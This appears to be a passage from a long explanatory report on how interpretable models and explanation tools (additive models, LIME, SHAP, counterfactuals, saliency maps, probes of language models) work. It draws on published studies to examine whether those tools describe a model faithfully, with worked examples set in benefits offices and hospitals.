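Shortcuts are possible because a dataset rarely determines a single model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. In several fields, including medical imaging and language processing, the researchers found that such models could behave very differently in use, even when their training differed only in the random seed.

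A buyer may therefore learn less from a published accuracy figure than it seems. DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that researchers often publish instructions for building a model instead of the model itself. Because training involves randomness, he said, the same instructions can produce a range of models, so his team trained hundreds of variants. Similarly, when a supplier retrains its system every year, the new version may match the old one on the supplier's test but treat some claimants differently.

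Researchers can look for these hidden differences deliberately. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a method that trains several models together, requiring them to do about equally well on familiar data but to behave differently on unfamiliar data. The more models the method can find, the further the data are from determining a single answer. All but the simplest tasks are underspecified to some degree, so the result is not a pass or fail. According to the paper, good results on unfamiliar data may also be accidental. If ten models agree on last year's files and disagree on this year's, the one that does best on this year's may do so by luck.

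Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, draws the more hopeful conclusion that if many different models fit a dataset about equally well, at least one may be simple enough to read. An office could then choose that model and lose little or no accuracy. Whether this works depends on the data and on the kind of readable model available.

### How to read an additive model

The readable model that Caruana and colleagues trained was a generalised additive model. It calculates a score as

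score = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

where *b* is a baseline, each *x* is one fact about the patient and each *f* is a curve that turns that fact into points. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−score), converts the total into a probability. In logistic regression every curve is a straight line. Here a curve can have any shape, but because the model simply adds the points together, a reader can study the curve for age without knowing anything else about the patient.

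The training program can build the curves by boosting. It starts with flat curves and compares the predictions with the known outcomes. It then fits a very small decision tree that can use only age, and adds a fraction of the result to the age curve. It does the same for each of the other facts in turn, using the remaining errors, and repeats the whole cycle many times. Caruana and colleagues used a version that can also include selected pairs of facts, each shown as a coloured grid instead of a curve. Their pneumonia model had 46 single facts and 10 pairs. They repeated the training on 100 resampled versions of the data to see how much each curve varied. Amsterdam later chose a boosted additive model for its attempt to screen welfare applications.

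The age curve is flat at about −0.27 points from age 18 to 50. It then rises, slowly at first, crosses zero at about 70, and reaches 0.20 at age 82 and 0.35 at 86. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10 per cent. If everything else contributes zero points, the model gives a 45-year-old a risk of 7.8 per cent and an 86-year-old 13.6 per cent.

The curve also has a small jump at age 67, which Caruana and colleagues thought might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. Another jump, at 86, may be due to doctors treating very old patients differently or to noise in the data. The curve drops after 100, but the researchers did not believe the drop because so few patients were that old. They suspect that other accurate models contain similar jumps that nobody notices.

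The heart-rate curve looked strange in the normal range, so the researchers checked the records and found no patient with a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered zero for everyone whose heart rate seemed normal, which covered 91 per cent of patients. If a hospital had later entered real heart rates, the model would have assessed patients with normal rates using a part of the curve based on no data.

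Additive models get harder to read as they grow. Caruana and colleagues also built one to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms, so they listed the largest contributions for individual patients. For one patient with a 93 per cent predicted risk, the top six were all drugs, most of them associated with cancer treatment. Together they added about 1.54 points, and her total was nearly 5 points above the baseline, so a doctor who read those six lines would have seen about a third of what raised the prediction. The doctor could still read any of the other terms, but no one is likely to review them all in the way that exposed the asthma pattern.

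Both additive models did well against less readable alternatives:

| Model | Can a person read it? | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | yes, with more effort | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | no | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | no | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

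The additive model with pairs had the highest AUC on pneumonia, and boosted trees beat it by only 0.0002 on hospital readmission. In these comparisons, the additive models gave up almost no accuracy to be readable, while logistic regression gave up more. Part of the additive models' advantage came from fitting curves to exact values. When the researchers replaced exact ages and measurements with the ranges medical experts had chosen for logistic regression, the AUC of the model with pairs fell by about 0.01.

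The table doesn't include a neural network, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes the new pneumonia model as equal to the best networks from the 1990s. These results come from the method's developers and cover two medical datasets. They show that a readable model can match an opaque one, but not how often this happens.

### Rudin's argument and the COMPAS comparisons

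In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argues that complicated models often have little or no advantage in accuracy when the data are well organised and each input means something. A person who can read a model can find errors in the data, fix them and train a better model, as the heart-rate curve suggests. She objects to post-hoc explanations because they cannot match the original model everywhere. If one did, the office could use it instead of the original.

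Rudin argues that a large set of models with nearly the same accuracy probably includes a simple one. Nothing guarantees this for a particular dataset, and finding a simple model can take a great deal of computation because the program may have to search a huge number of possible rules. Rudin thinks the effort is justified when a decision can seriously harm someone. She also points out that companies have little reason to make that effort, since a formula that fits on an index card is hard to sell.

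Her main example is COMPAS, the reoffending score whose use in sentencing was at issue in the Loomis case in Wisconsin. Researchers can study its accuracy because ProPublica published records of defendants from Broward County, Florida, with their scores and later arrests. A program called CORELS learned a set of rules from these records. They predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else they predict no arrest. Rudin reports that these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS.

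Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, made a similar comparison on 7,214 defendants:

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65.4% |
| Logistic regression with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions | 66.8% |
| Logistic regression with seven inputs | 66.6% |
| A more flexible, less readable model with the same seven inputs | 65.2% |

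About 45 per cent of these defendants reoffended within two years, so predicting that nobody would reoffend gives 55 per cent accuracy. All four methods improve on this by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the secret and more flexible methods are not noticeably more accurate than the others. A court that used the two-input formula would have lost no accuracy on these records, and a defendant could have checked the calculation, including whether the clerk had entered the right number of convictions.

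The comparison is weaker evidence about complex machine learning in general. Dressel and Farid describe COMPAS as using 137 inputs, but its maker replied that most of these serve other purposes and that the reoffending score uses only six. If so, COMPAS is opaque mainly because its maker keeps it secret. The results may also be similar because such records contain only a weak signal about a person's next two years, and a simple formula can capture most of it. The study also measures reoffending by whether the police arrested someone, which is not quite the same as whether that person committed a crime.

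### Where opaque models lead

Diane Coyle, an economist, takes the opposite view in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*. She writes that performance and explainability often conflict, and that in policy areas where many influences interact, machine learning will often be more useful the more of a black box it is. She reports no measurement of the accuracy gap between black-box and readable models. She cites a model in which algorithmic bail decisions would make the US prison population 40 per cent smaller without raising reoffending, but this compares the algorithm with human judges, not with a readable score, which might achieve much of the same improvement.

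The evidence for her view is much stronger for images. An additive model needs inputs that mean something on their own, and a single pixel does not, since the pixel that shows a horse's ear in one photograph can show sky in the next. In the study by Lapuschkin and colleagues, the neural network had an average precision of 72.12 per cent across all 20 kinds of object, against 59.99 per cent for the Fisher vector model. A readable model would probably trail the network by more than these 12 points, since the Fisher vector model, which relied on the copyright tag, was not readable either. Its last step was a linear classifier, but the inputs to that step were thousands of numbers that nobody could interpret.

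Free text presents a similar difficulty. A model that adds up a weight for each word is easy to read, but it gives "fraud" the same weight in a claimant's confession as in a complaint about a stolen identity. A model that distinguishes the two has to consider words together, so it is no longer a simple, readable sum. An office can sometimes avoid this by having staff or software extract a few meaningful facts from the letter and feeding those to a readable model. If software extracts the facts, that step may be opaque, but a person can check each fact against the letter.

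Even on tables, readable models are sometimes less accurate than opaque ones. On another of the 1990s pneumonia datasets, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, though the boosted additive models of 2015 did not yet exist. Opaque methods have also improved since then. *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, beat all earlier methods on tables with up to 10,000 rows. The pneumonia training set, with 9,847 patients, is just within that range. But the paper summarises the lead on a scale that sets the best method on each dataset to 1 and the worst to 0, so the difference could be many errors or very few. An office can measure the gap on its own task only by training both kinds of model on its own files.

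It also has to decide which files to test them on. If the test files come from the same source as the training records, part of the opaque model's lead may come from a shortcut. The COVID-19 networks had an AUC above 0.99 on familiar images. A hypothetical readable model with an AUC of 0.85 would have looked far worse on that test, but it would have been the better choice at a new hospital if its AUC had stayed the same there. Simplicity alone would not have ensured this, since the simpler models that DeGrave and colleagues tried showed the same drop in performance.

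### What one percentage point is worth

Suppose an office makes 100,000 decisions a year and has a choice between an opaque model that is right 90 per cent of the time and a readable one that is right 89 per cent of the time. The opaque model makes 10,000 errors and the readable one 11,000. If staff cannot catch any of the opaque model's errors, they would have to catch 1,000 of the readable model's 11,000, or about 9 per cent, to make up for the lower accuracy. The share depends heavily on how accurate the models are to begin with:

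| Opaque model | Its errors | Errors of a readable model one point worse | Share staff must catch to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% correct | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| 90% correct | 10,000 | 11,000 | 9% |
| 67% correct | 33,000 | 34,000 | 3% |

Staff can easily recover a lost percentage point of accuracy if the tool is about as accurate as the COMPAS alternatives, but if it is almost always right, they would have to find half of all its errors to do so.

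The figures do not account for mistakes by staff. In the middle row, the readable model makes 89,000 correct decisions. If reviewers wrongly overturn 1 per cent of those, they add 890 errors and must catch about 17 per cent of the model's errors to end up with no more errors than the opaque model. Staff may also catch some of the opaque model's errors, for instance because a claimant sends in a missing document. If they catch 10 per cent of those, they need to catch about 18 per cent of the readable model's, even without any wrongful reversals. The office should also weigh different kinds of error separately, since a wrongful accusation of fraud may do far more harm than a missed overpayment.

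Besides reviewing decisions one at a time, people can recover the lost accuracy by correcting the model itself. The doctors who noticed the asthma rule could correct it once, for every future patient. In the benefits example, the filing rule made 260 errors per 1,000 claims after the deadline moved, and the income rule made 10, a difference of 25,000 errors on 100,000 claims. If a readable model makes 1,000 extra errors a year, it still reduces errors on average when the chance that it prevents a failure on that scale in a given year is above 4 per cent. It can prevent such a failure only if the opaque model contains this kind of shortcut, conditions change so that the shortcut matters, and a person reading the readable model can spot and remove it.

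Regular testing reduces this advantage. If inspectors checked a fresh random sample every three months, the office would also discover the filing shortcut in an opaque model, after roughly 6,250 extra errors instead of 25,000. The readable model would then need a 16 per cent chance of preventing the failure to avoid as many errors, on average, as its lower accuracy adds. For the pneumonia model, quarterly testing would not have reduced the value of being able to read the rule, because checks on current patients would have kept finding no problem.

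## How explanation tools work, and how they fare when tested

A supplier that sells an office an opaque scoring model can also offer a tool that produces a post-hoc explanation of each score without changing the model. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations can work by querying the model, so staff can use them even if the supplier keeps the parameters secret. Saliency maps, which highlight the influential parts of an image, usually require white-box access. An explanation from any of these tools can look sensible but misdescribe the model, so researchers have looked for tests of faithfulness that don't depend on how convincing an explanation looks.

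### Imitating the model near one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME explains a single output by building a simpler model that only needs to match the original on similar inputs.

Suppose a model reads letters from claimants and gives one letter a high fraud score. The LIME program makes thousands of copies of the letter, deletes different words at random from each copy, and has the model score them all. It then fits a weighted sum to those scores, in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed number of points when it is present. Copies closer to the original letter count for more in the fit. The sum may use only a few words, perhaps ten, and the points for those words are the explanation. For a table, the program changes the values in the fields instead of deleting words.

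LIME chooses the simple model *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + *Ω*(*g*). Here *f* is the opaque model, *L* measures how far *g*'s scores are from *f*'s on the copies, *π* gives nearby copies more weight in that measure, and *Ω* penalises *g*'s complexity.

To test faithfulness, Ribeiro and his co-authors trained models they could read, logistic regressions and decision trees, on product reviews. They limited each model to ten words per review and counted how many of those words the explanations recovered. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent. A cruder method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because deleting a single word often did not change the prediction. For the same reason, a tester who changes one input at a time will miss the either-sign fraud rule.

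An opaque model may not be as easy to imitate as these models were. If its score is highly nonlinear even among very similar cases, no weighted sum will describe it well. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the program can measure how closely the sum matches the model on the altered copies and show the user the result. An office should ask for that figure with every explanation.

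Someone must also decide how close a copy must be to the original case to count. Suppose a fraud score rises with monthly earnings up to £1,000 and falls steeply after that. For a claimant who earns £900, a fit to copies between £850 and £950 shows that higher earnings raise the score, while a fit to copies between £0 and £3,000 may show the opposite. Each fit describes the model correctly over its range, but only the first shows what a small rise in this claimant's earnings would do. *Why Should I Trust You?* does not offer a general rule for setting the width. The copies are also random, so a second run can produce different copies and a different explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Running the program several times on the same case is an easy way to see how much the answer varies.

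### Dividing a score among its inputs

SHAP compares one person's score with a baseline, usually the model's average score over a set of past cases, and divides the difference among the inputs. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) took the method of division from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payoff among the players who earned it together.

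Suppose the average score is 10 per cent. When the program knows only that input A is present, the score is 20 per cent. When it knows only input B, the score stays at 10 per cent, and with both it is 40 per cent. The credit for the 30-point rise depends on which input the program adds first, so SHAP averages over the possible orders:

| Order | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 10 (from 10% to 20%) | 20 (from 20% to 40%) |
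| B first, then A | 30 (from 10% to 40%) | 0 (from 10% to 10%) |
| Average | 20 | 10 |

A receives 20 points and B receives 10, which together make up the 30-point rise. With more inputs, the program does the same for every order. Equivalently, it calculates for input *i*

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where *M* is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, and *v*(*S*) is the score when the program knows only the inputs in *S*. Seven inputs give 128 sets, but 20 give more than a million, so for larger models the program estimates the values from a sample. Lundberg and Lee showed that one way to do this is to keep LIME's procedure of fitting a weighted sum to altered cases and change how much each case counts.

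They also proved that, among methods that express a score as a sum of contributions, only this formula has all three of the following properties. The contributions add up exactly to the score. An absent input has a contribution of zero. If the model changes so that an input's effect is at least as large in every combination of inputs, that input's contribution does not fall. The theorem is a good reason to prefer SHAP if an office needs to divide a score in a way that has these properties, but it does not show that a claimant or caseworker needs the score divided.

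In the example, removing A would lower the score by 30 points, from 40 per cent to 10, although SHAP gives A only 20 points. Removing B would lower it by 20, although B received only 10. The two inputs reinforce each other, and the attribution doesn't show this, so a caseworker might misread A's 20 points as the amount by which the score would fall without A. SHAP would also give A 20 points and B 10 in a model where the inputs simply add up, with scores of 30 per cent for A alone, 20 per cent for B alone and 40 per cent for both. A claimant who got rid of A would score 10 per cent under the first model and 20 per cent under the second.

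The numbers also describe the model's score, not what would happen if the person's circumstances changed. If A is a recent change of address, the claimant cannot remove it by moving back, because that would be another change of address. The numbers don't show that the model is right about the world either. The pneumonia model had learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk, so a faithful explanation would have reported that asthma reduced the score. A doctor could have used this to find the fault, but a patient might have found it reassuring.

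### What the program puts in the gaps

Most models cannot produce a score with an input missing, so scoring "A alone" still requires a value for B. The program fills in B with values from past cases and averages the resulting scores. It can draw these values from all past cases, which treats A and B as independent, or only from cases where A is similar to its value in this case. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way but often approximate it in the first, which is easier to compute.

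The choice can decide whether SHAP finds a shortcut. In the benefits office's 1,000 old files, undeclared income and late filing always occur together and every fraud rule flags the same 50 people, so the average score is 5 per cent and a flagged person's score is 100. SHAP has 95 points to divide:

| Rule | Income / filing date, gaps filled from all files | Income / filing date, gaps filled from similar files |
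|---|---|---|
| Income only | 95 / 0 | 47.5 / 47.5 |
| Late filing only | 0 / 95 | 47.5 / 47.5 |
| Either sign | 47.5 / 47.5 | 47.5 / 47.5 |
| Both signs | 47.5 / 47.5 | 47.5 / 47.5 |

When the program draws from all files, it scores imaginary people who filed on time but hid their income, and this exposes the late-filing rule before the deadline changes. When it draws only from similar files, everyone with undeclared income has also filed late, so the program never separates the two signs and gives half the credit to an input that the income rule does not use. But drawing from all files also produces some impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of contributions, and the model's scores for them may be meaningless.

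Neither version distinguishes a rule that raises a flag when either sign is present from one that requires both signs. A claimant would have to correct both signs to lose the flag under the first rule, but only one under the second.

### The nearest case with a different result

A counterfactual explanation can distinguish these two rules. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and is told she would have got it with £45,000. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, and argued that none of these requires explaining the model's internal logic.

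To find such an explanation, a program keeps the model fixed and searches for an altered record *x*′ that makes

*λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

as small as possible. The first term is large when the new score is far from the wanted score *y*′, and the second is large when the altered record is far from the real one, *x*. The program raises *λ* until the new score is close enough to the target. Starting the search from different random records can produce several alternatives.

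Everything then depends on the distance *d*. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance test score and race, using data known to produce models biased against black students. They asked what would give each student an average prediction. The answers for one student were:

| Record | Grade average | Test score | Race |
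|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own | 3.3 | 28.0 | black |
| Nearest by plain squared distance | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Nearest by squared distance, scaled to each input's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Nearest by absolute distance, scaled in a similar way | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

Plain distance counts one point of grade average the same as one point on the test, although grades vary far less. Using it produced an impossible grade average of −1.6 for another student. Wachter and colleagues preferred scaled absolute distance because it tends to change only a few inputs, which keeps the explanation short enough to fit in a sentence. They see it as a starting point to refine for each application, and often recommend giving several counterfactuals instead of one.

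The race column shows that the prediction for this student depended on race. No counterfactual changed race for the white students, but race may still have affected their predictions, because the program had found smaller changes that would produce an average score. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistical analysis is a better way to find systematic bias than explanations of single decisions.

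Anyone who can query the model can check a counterfactual by entering the altered record, which is an advantage over an attribution. But a correct counterfactual can still leave out most of what matters. Under the both-signs rule, the office could truthfully tell a claimant that she would not have been flagged if she had filed on time, without mentioning her undeclared income, even though declaring it would also have removed the flag.

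The search also treats the inputs as independent, so it can change income without changing anything else. But a person who raises her income from £30,000 to £45,000 by taking a new job also loses her years with the same employer, and the model may refuse her again. Wachter and colleagues defend the simplification because an accurate model of causes is hard to build and explain, and because a claimant who only wants to check her record for errors doesn't need one. To advise her on a future application, the office should enter all the changes that would realistically happen together. It can't promise any result if it may retrain the model before she reapplies.

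### Scrambling the model to test the map

Saliency maps are the usual way to explain models that analyse images, such as those used on X-rays. The simplest kind colours each pixel according to its gradient, which is how much the model's score would change if that pixel changed very slightly. Other methods process the gradients to produce a cleaner map, but the processing makes it harder to tell whether the map reflects the model or just the input image.

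Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by erasing what trained image networks had learned. They replaced the parameters of several networks, including a large one called Inception v3, with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back towards the input. After each step they redrew the map for the same image and measured how similar it was to the original map. A map that is useful for finding faults in a model should change when what the model learned has been erased.

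Randomizing the network's parameters changed plain gradient maps and those from GradCAM, which uses the network's last image-processing layer to mark broad regions. Maps from Guided Backprop, which discards negative values as it traces the score back through the network, stayed the same even when every parameter was random. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM and Guided Backprop, also failed this test.

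In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it. The researchers also ran an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in an image without using a trained model, and its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps.

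Two other methods, Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input, gave mixed results. The first adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and the second multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. After the researchers randomised many layers of Inception v3, a person could still make out the bird in the photograph on both maps. But the signs, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, lost their relation to those on the original maps almost as soon as the randomisation began. Both methods multiply by pixel values, so the photograph shows through regardless of what the model has learned.

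*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this ranking by showing that the randomisation test's result depends on the images and the task. Its experiments used pictures of several objects, only one of which determined the label, so the right area to highlight was known in advance. Guided Backprop and plain gradients both highlighted the correct object, and both produced visibly different maps for a random model, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method. When a picture contains a single object, almost any map will highlight it, so the maps for a trained and a random model can look alike.

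Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier called HiT and reports that randomising the parameters greatly altered the maps. The paper concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the test supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the parameters. A program that used the parameters to place dots arbitrarily on the image would also pass. For a hospital, the test with a known answer is more informative. Staff can have the supplier train a copy of the model on images where a small mark reveals the diagnosis. After confirming that the copy relies on the mark, they can check whether the map highlights it.

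### Different answers from different tools

The scoring model in a benefits office rarely comes with a known answer of that kind, so analysts often run several tools and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. When comparing methods, they looked at which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. They rarely compared the raw numbers, which they knew were on different scales.

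The researchers then measured disagreement among six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, and four based on gradients. One dataset had seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants, and the models predicted whether COMPAS had rated each defendant high or low risk. When the researchers compared how the methods ranked all seven facts for a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, meaning that facts near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other.

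Some of the agreement between methods was guaranteed by how it was measured. For the defendants, the comparison used each method's five most important facts out of seven, and any two such lists must share at least three. The methods disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 inputs, where they had more room to differ. On news articles, two methods gave the same position to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in most comparisons. For images, the results depended on what counted as an input. LIME and SHAP agreed closely when each input was a whole region of the picture, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between two gradient methods on single pixels was 0.001.

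Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the example with inputs A and B, removing A lowers the score by 30 points, adding A to the comparison score raises it by 10, and SHAP assigns A 20. All three numbers are correct. Krishna and colleagues found disagreement even for logistic regression, where anyone can read the weights. A gradient method ranks such a model's inputs by their weights. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent inputs, SHAP multiplies each weight by the difference between the person's value and the average. If income has the largest weight but an applicant's income is exactly average, income ranks first under the gradient method and last under SHAP.

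Choosing between the lists therefore requires a clear question, but the analysts in one study often chose without one. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned which explanation better matched intuition. Of the 14 participants who had faced such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve them, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. These numbers are small, but any reliance on intuition is worrying. An experienced inspector would think the correct explanation of the late-filing rule looked wrong, because the rule itself is wrong.

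*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it more often. This changes the model and may make it easier to describe, but two methods can agree on a misleading explanation. An office that trained its model this way would still have to test the explanations against the model's outputs.

### A theorem about attributions, and its conditions

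People often use an attribution to predict what would happen if an input changed. For example, they assume that if income raised the score, more income would raise it further, or that changing an input with zero points would make no difference. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for many models these predictions are no more reliable than guessing.

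A model with only one input, monthly earnings, shows why. SHAP's points must add up to the difference between the person's score and the average, so earnings get the whole difference. If a claimant's score is 40 per cent and the average is 30, earnings get +10 points. Two models can both produce these figures even if the score rises with earnings at her level in one and falls in the other, so she can't tell from the +10 whether earning slightly more would help. If her score equalled the average, earnings would get zero points, even though the model uses nothing else. If she could see the model's curve, as in an additive model, she could see immediately whether earning slightly more would help.

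The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the points add up to the difference from the average. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each input gets the points it would get on its own. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the person fixed and changes it far away, among the cases that make up the average. This lets Bilodeau and colleagues give the input any number of points, whatever the model does nearby. No rule for reading the points can then distinguish two kinds of nearby behaviour, such as rising and falling, better than chance across all the models in question.

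The theorem has two conditions that matter in practice. The input must be able to take a range of values around the person's own, with some comparison cases outside that range, and the set of possible models must include nonlinear ones, such as most neural networks. If the model is linear, the theorem does not apply and the attributions are informative. The theorem also does not apply to inputs that take only a few values, which is why SHAP could expose the late-filing rule in a table of yes-or-no signs.

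A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether ordinary models cause this trouble, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 cases per dataset, they raised and lowered one input by up to a tenth of its full range and recorded the model's output. They then checked whether each tool's points could predict if raising the input would increase the output and if the model was sensitive to the input at all.

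SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all of these experiments. LIME and plain gradients, which examine only small changes to the case being explained, did much better on some of the tables, though not all. On images, every method was close to guessing. The researchers suspect that the models for tables were simple enough for a local method to follow. The networks and datasets were small, so the results don't give a failure rate for any particular commercial system. But a user can't tell from an attribution alone whether the method has worked in her case.

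In SHAP's defense, it was built to divide a score, not to predict the effect of a change. But users do treat it as a prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then querying the model directly with several values of the input in question. This takes many queries when many inputs may act together. For ten inputs, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would give a roughly 90 per cent chance of detecting a one-point change in the output, provided the output never changes faster than the inputs do. By the same formula, a dozen queries are more than enough for a single input. A caseworker who wants to know whether one claimant's score depends on her filing date can get a reliable answer this way without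 an explanation tool.

### Using the tools to find faults

Direct queries work only for someone who already suspects the filing date. The best argument for explanation tools is that they help people find which features to suspect. *Why Should I Trust You?* describes a classifier that sorted online discussion posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

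Ribeiro and colleagues then collected 819 web pages on each subject. On these, the classifier was right only 57.3 per cent of the time. They removed many of the misleading words from the training data and trained a second version, which was right 69.0 per cent of the time on the web pages but did worse than the first on the original test, at 88.6 per cent. They also had people with no training in machine learning read explanations and mark words that should not matter. Each person spent an average of 3.6 minutes on a round, and after three rounds the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages. The explanations did not have to be perfectly faithful, because the web pages were an independent check on whether removing the words had helped.

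Another experiment in the paper is weaker evidence. The researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then asked 27 graduate students about it before and after they saw explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. But the students didn't see a good classifier for comparison, so the fall in trust doesn't show that explanations helped them tell good classifiers from bad ones. Later experiments test more directly whether explanations improve people's decisions.

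*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* similarly treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model. In the heatmap studies of horses and chest X-rays, for example, the researchers edited the images to test what the maps had suggested. Barez and colleagues report similar demands in recent research on neural networks for claims that other people can reproduce and could prove false. A statement such as "the score depends on the filing date" meets that standard, since anyone with query access can test it. "The filing date contributed 47.5 points" is harder to test, because the number depends on the comparison cases and on how the program filled the gaps.

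This defence works better for finding faults than for letters to claimants or certificates of fairness. A false lead wastes an analyst's afternoon, but a claimant may change her job for nothing because of one. A tool can also miss a fault, so an explanation that shows nothing suspicious is not evidence that the model is sound. Research described in UNSW BusinessThink's *Beyond black box AI* shows that a model's owner can deliberately make such explanations misleading. An auditor who depends on the owner for explanations therefore needs her own access to query the model.

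The right check depends on who is using the tool and for what:

| User | Question | Tool | Check before relying on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Which facts in this file raised the score? | SHAP or LIME, as a list of facts to look up | Compare the facts with the claimant's documents, then change each one and rerun the score |
| Applicant | What would have led to a different decision? | Several counterfactual explanations | Have the office rerun the altered records, and ask whether the changes are possible and whether the same model will judge the next application |
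| Internal auditor | Does the model rely on something it should not? | SHAP or LIME across many files, to find suspects | Change each suspect input on a random sample of files, alone and together with related inputs, and compare error rates between groups |
| Procurement officer | Does the supplier's explanation tool describe this model? | The supplier's own tool, run on a model with a planted shortcut | See whether the tool finds the shortcut, whether its output changes when the supplier scrambles the model, and whether repeated runs agree |

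## Looking inside language models, and checking the reasons they give

A caseworker can test whether a fraud score depends on the filing date because the date has its own field. Testing is harder when a benefits office uses a language model to read claimants' letters and draft decisions, because letters aren't divided into fields. The drafts could depend on the facts, the spelling, a surname or the order of the paragraphs, and nobody can list every possibility in advance. Researchers have built tools to search for the causes inside the model. Officials usually read the reasons the model writes with its answer, which is easier.

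### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Its layers update these lists in turn. Some layers carry information from one token's list to another's, and others process each token separately with thousands of small units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers into a probability for every token that could come next.

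A typical neuron in a language model performs many functions that seem unrelated, according to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. As a result, researchers can't simply label each neuron with one concept and read the activations directly.

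Suppose a tiny network has two neurons and must record three concepts: rent, illness and divorce. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart, so that rent is (1, 0), illness is (−0.5, 0.87) and divorce is (−0.5, −0.87). When only one concept is present, the pair of numbers identifies it. But if all three are present, the pairs add up to (0, 0), the same as when none is present. The arrangement works only if few concepts occur together, which is true of most text. It also makes single neurons hard to interpret. The first neuron's value is −0.5 for both illness and divorce, so it has no sensible label. Researchers therefore look for directions in the activations instead of labelling neurons one by one.

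### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is used to find a direction that corresponds to a property chosen in advance. Suppose an auditor suspects that the letter-reading model can detect which claimants were born abroad. She runs the model on 2,000 letters from people whose birthplaces she knows and saves the activations from one layer. She then trains a logistic regression to predict birthplace from those activations. If it classifies new letters correctly, the activations contain information about birthplace.

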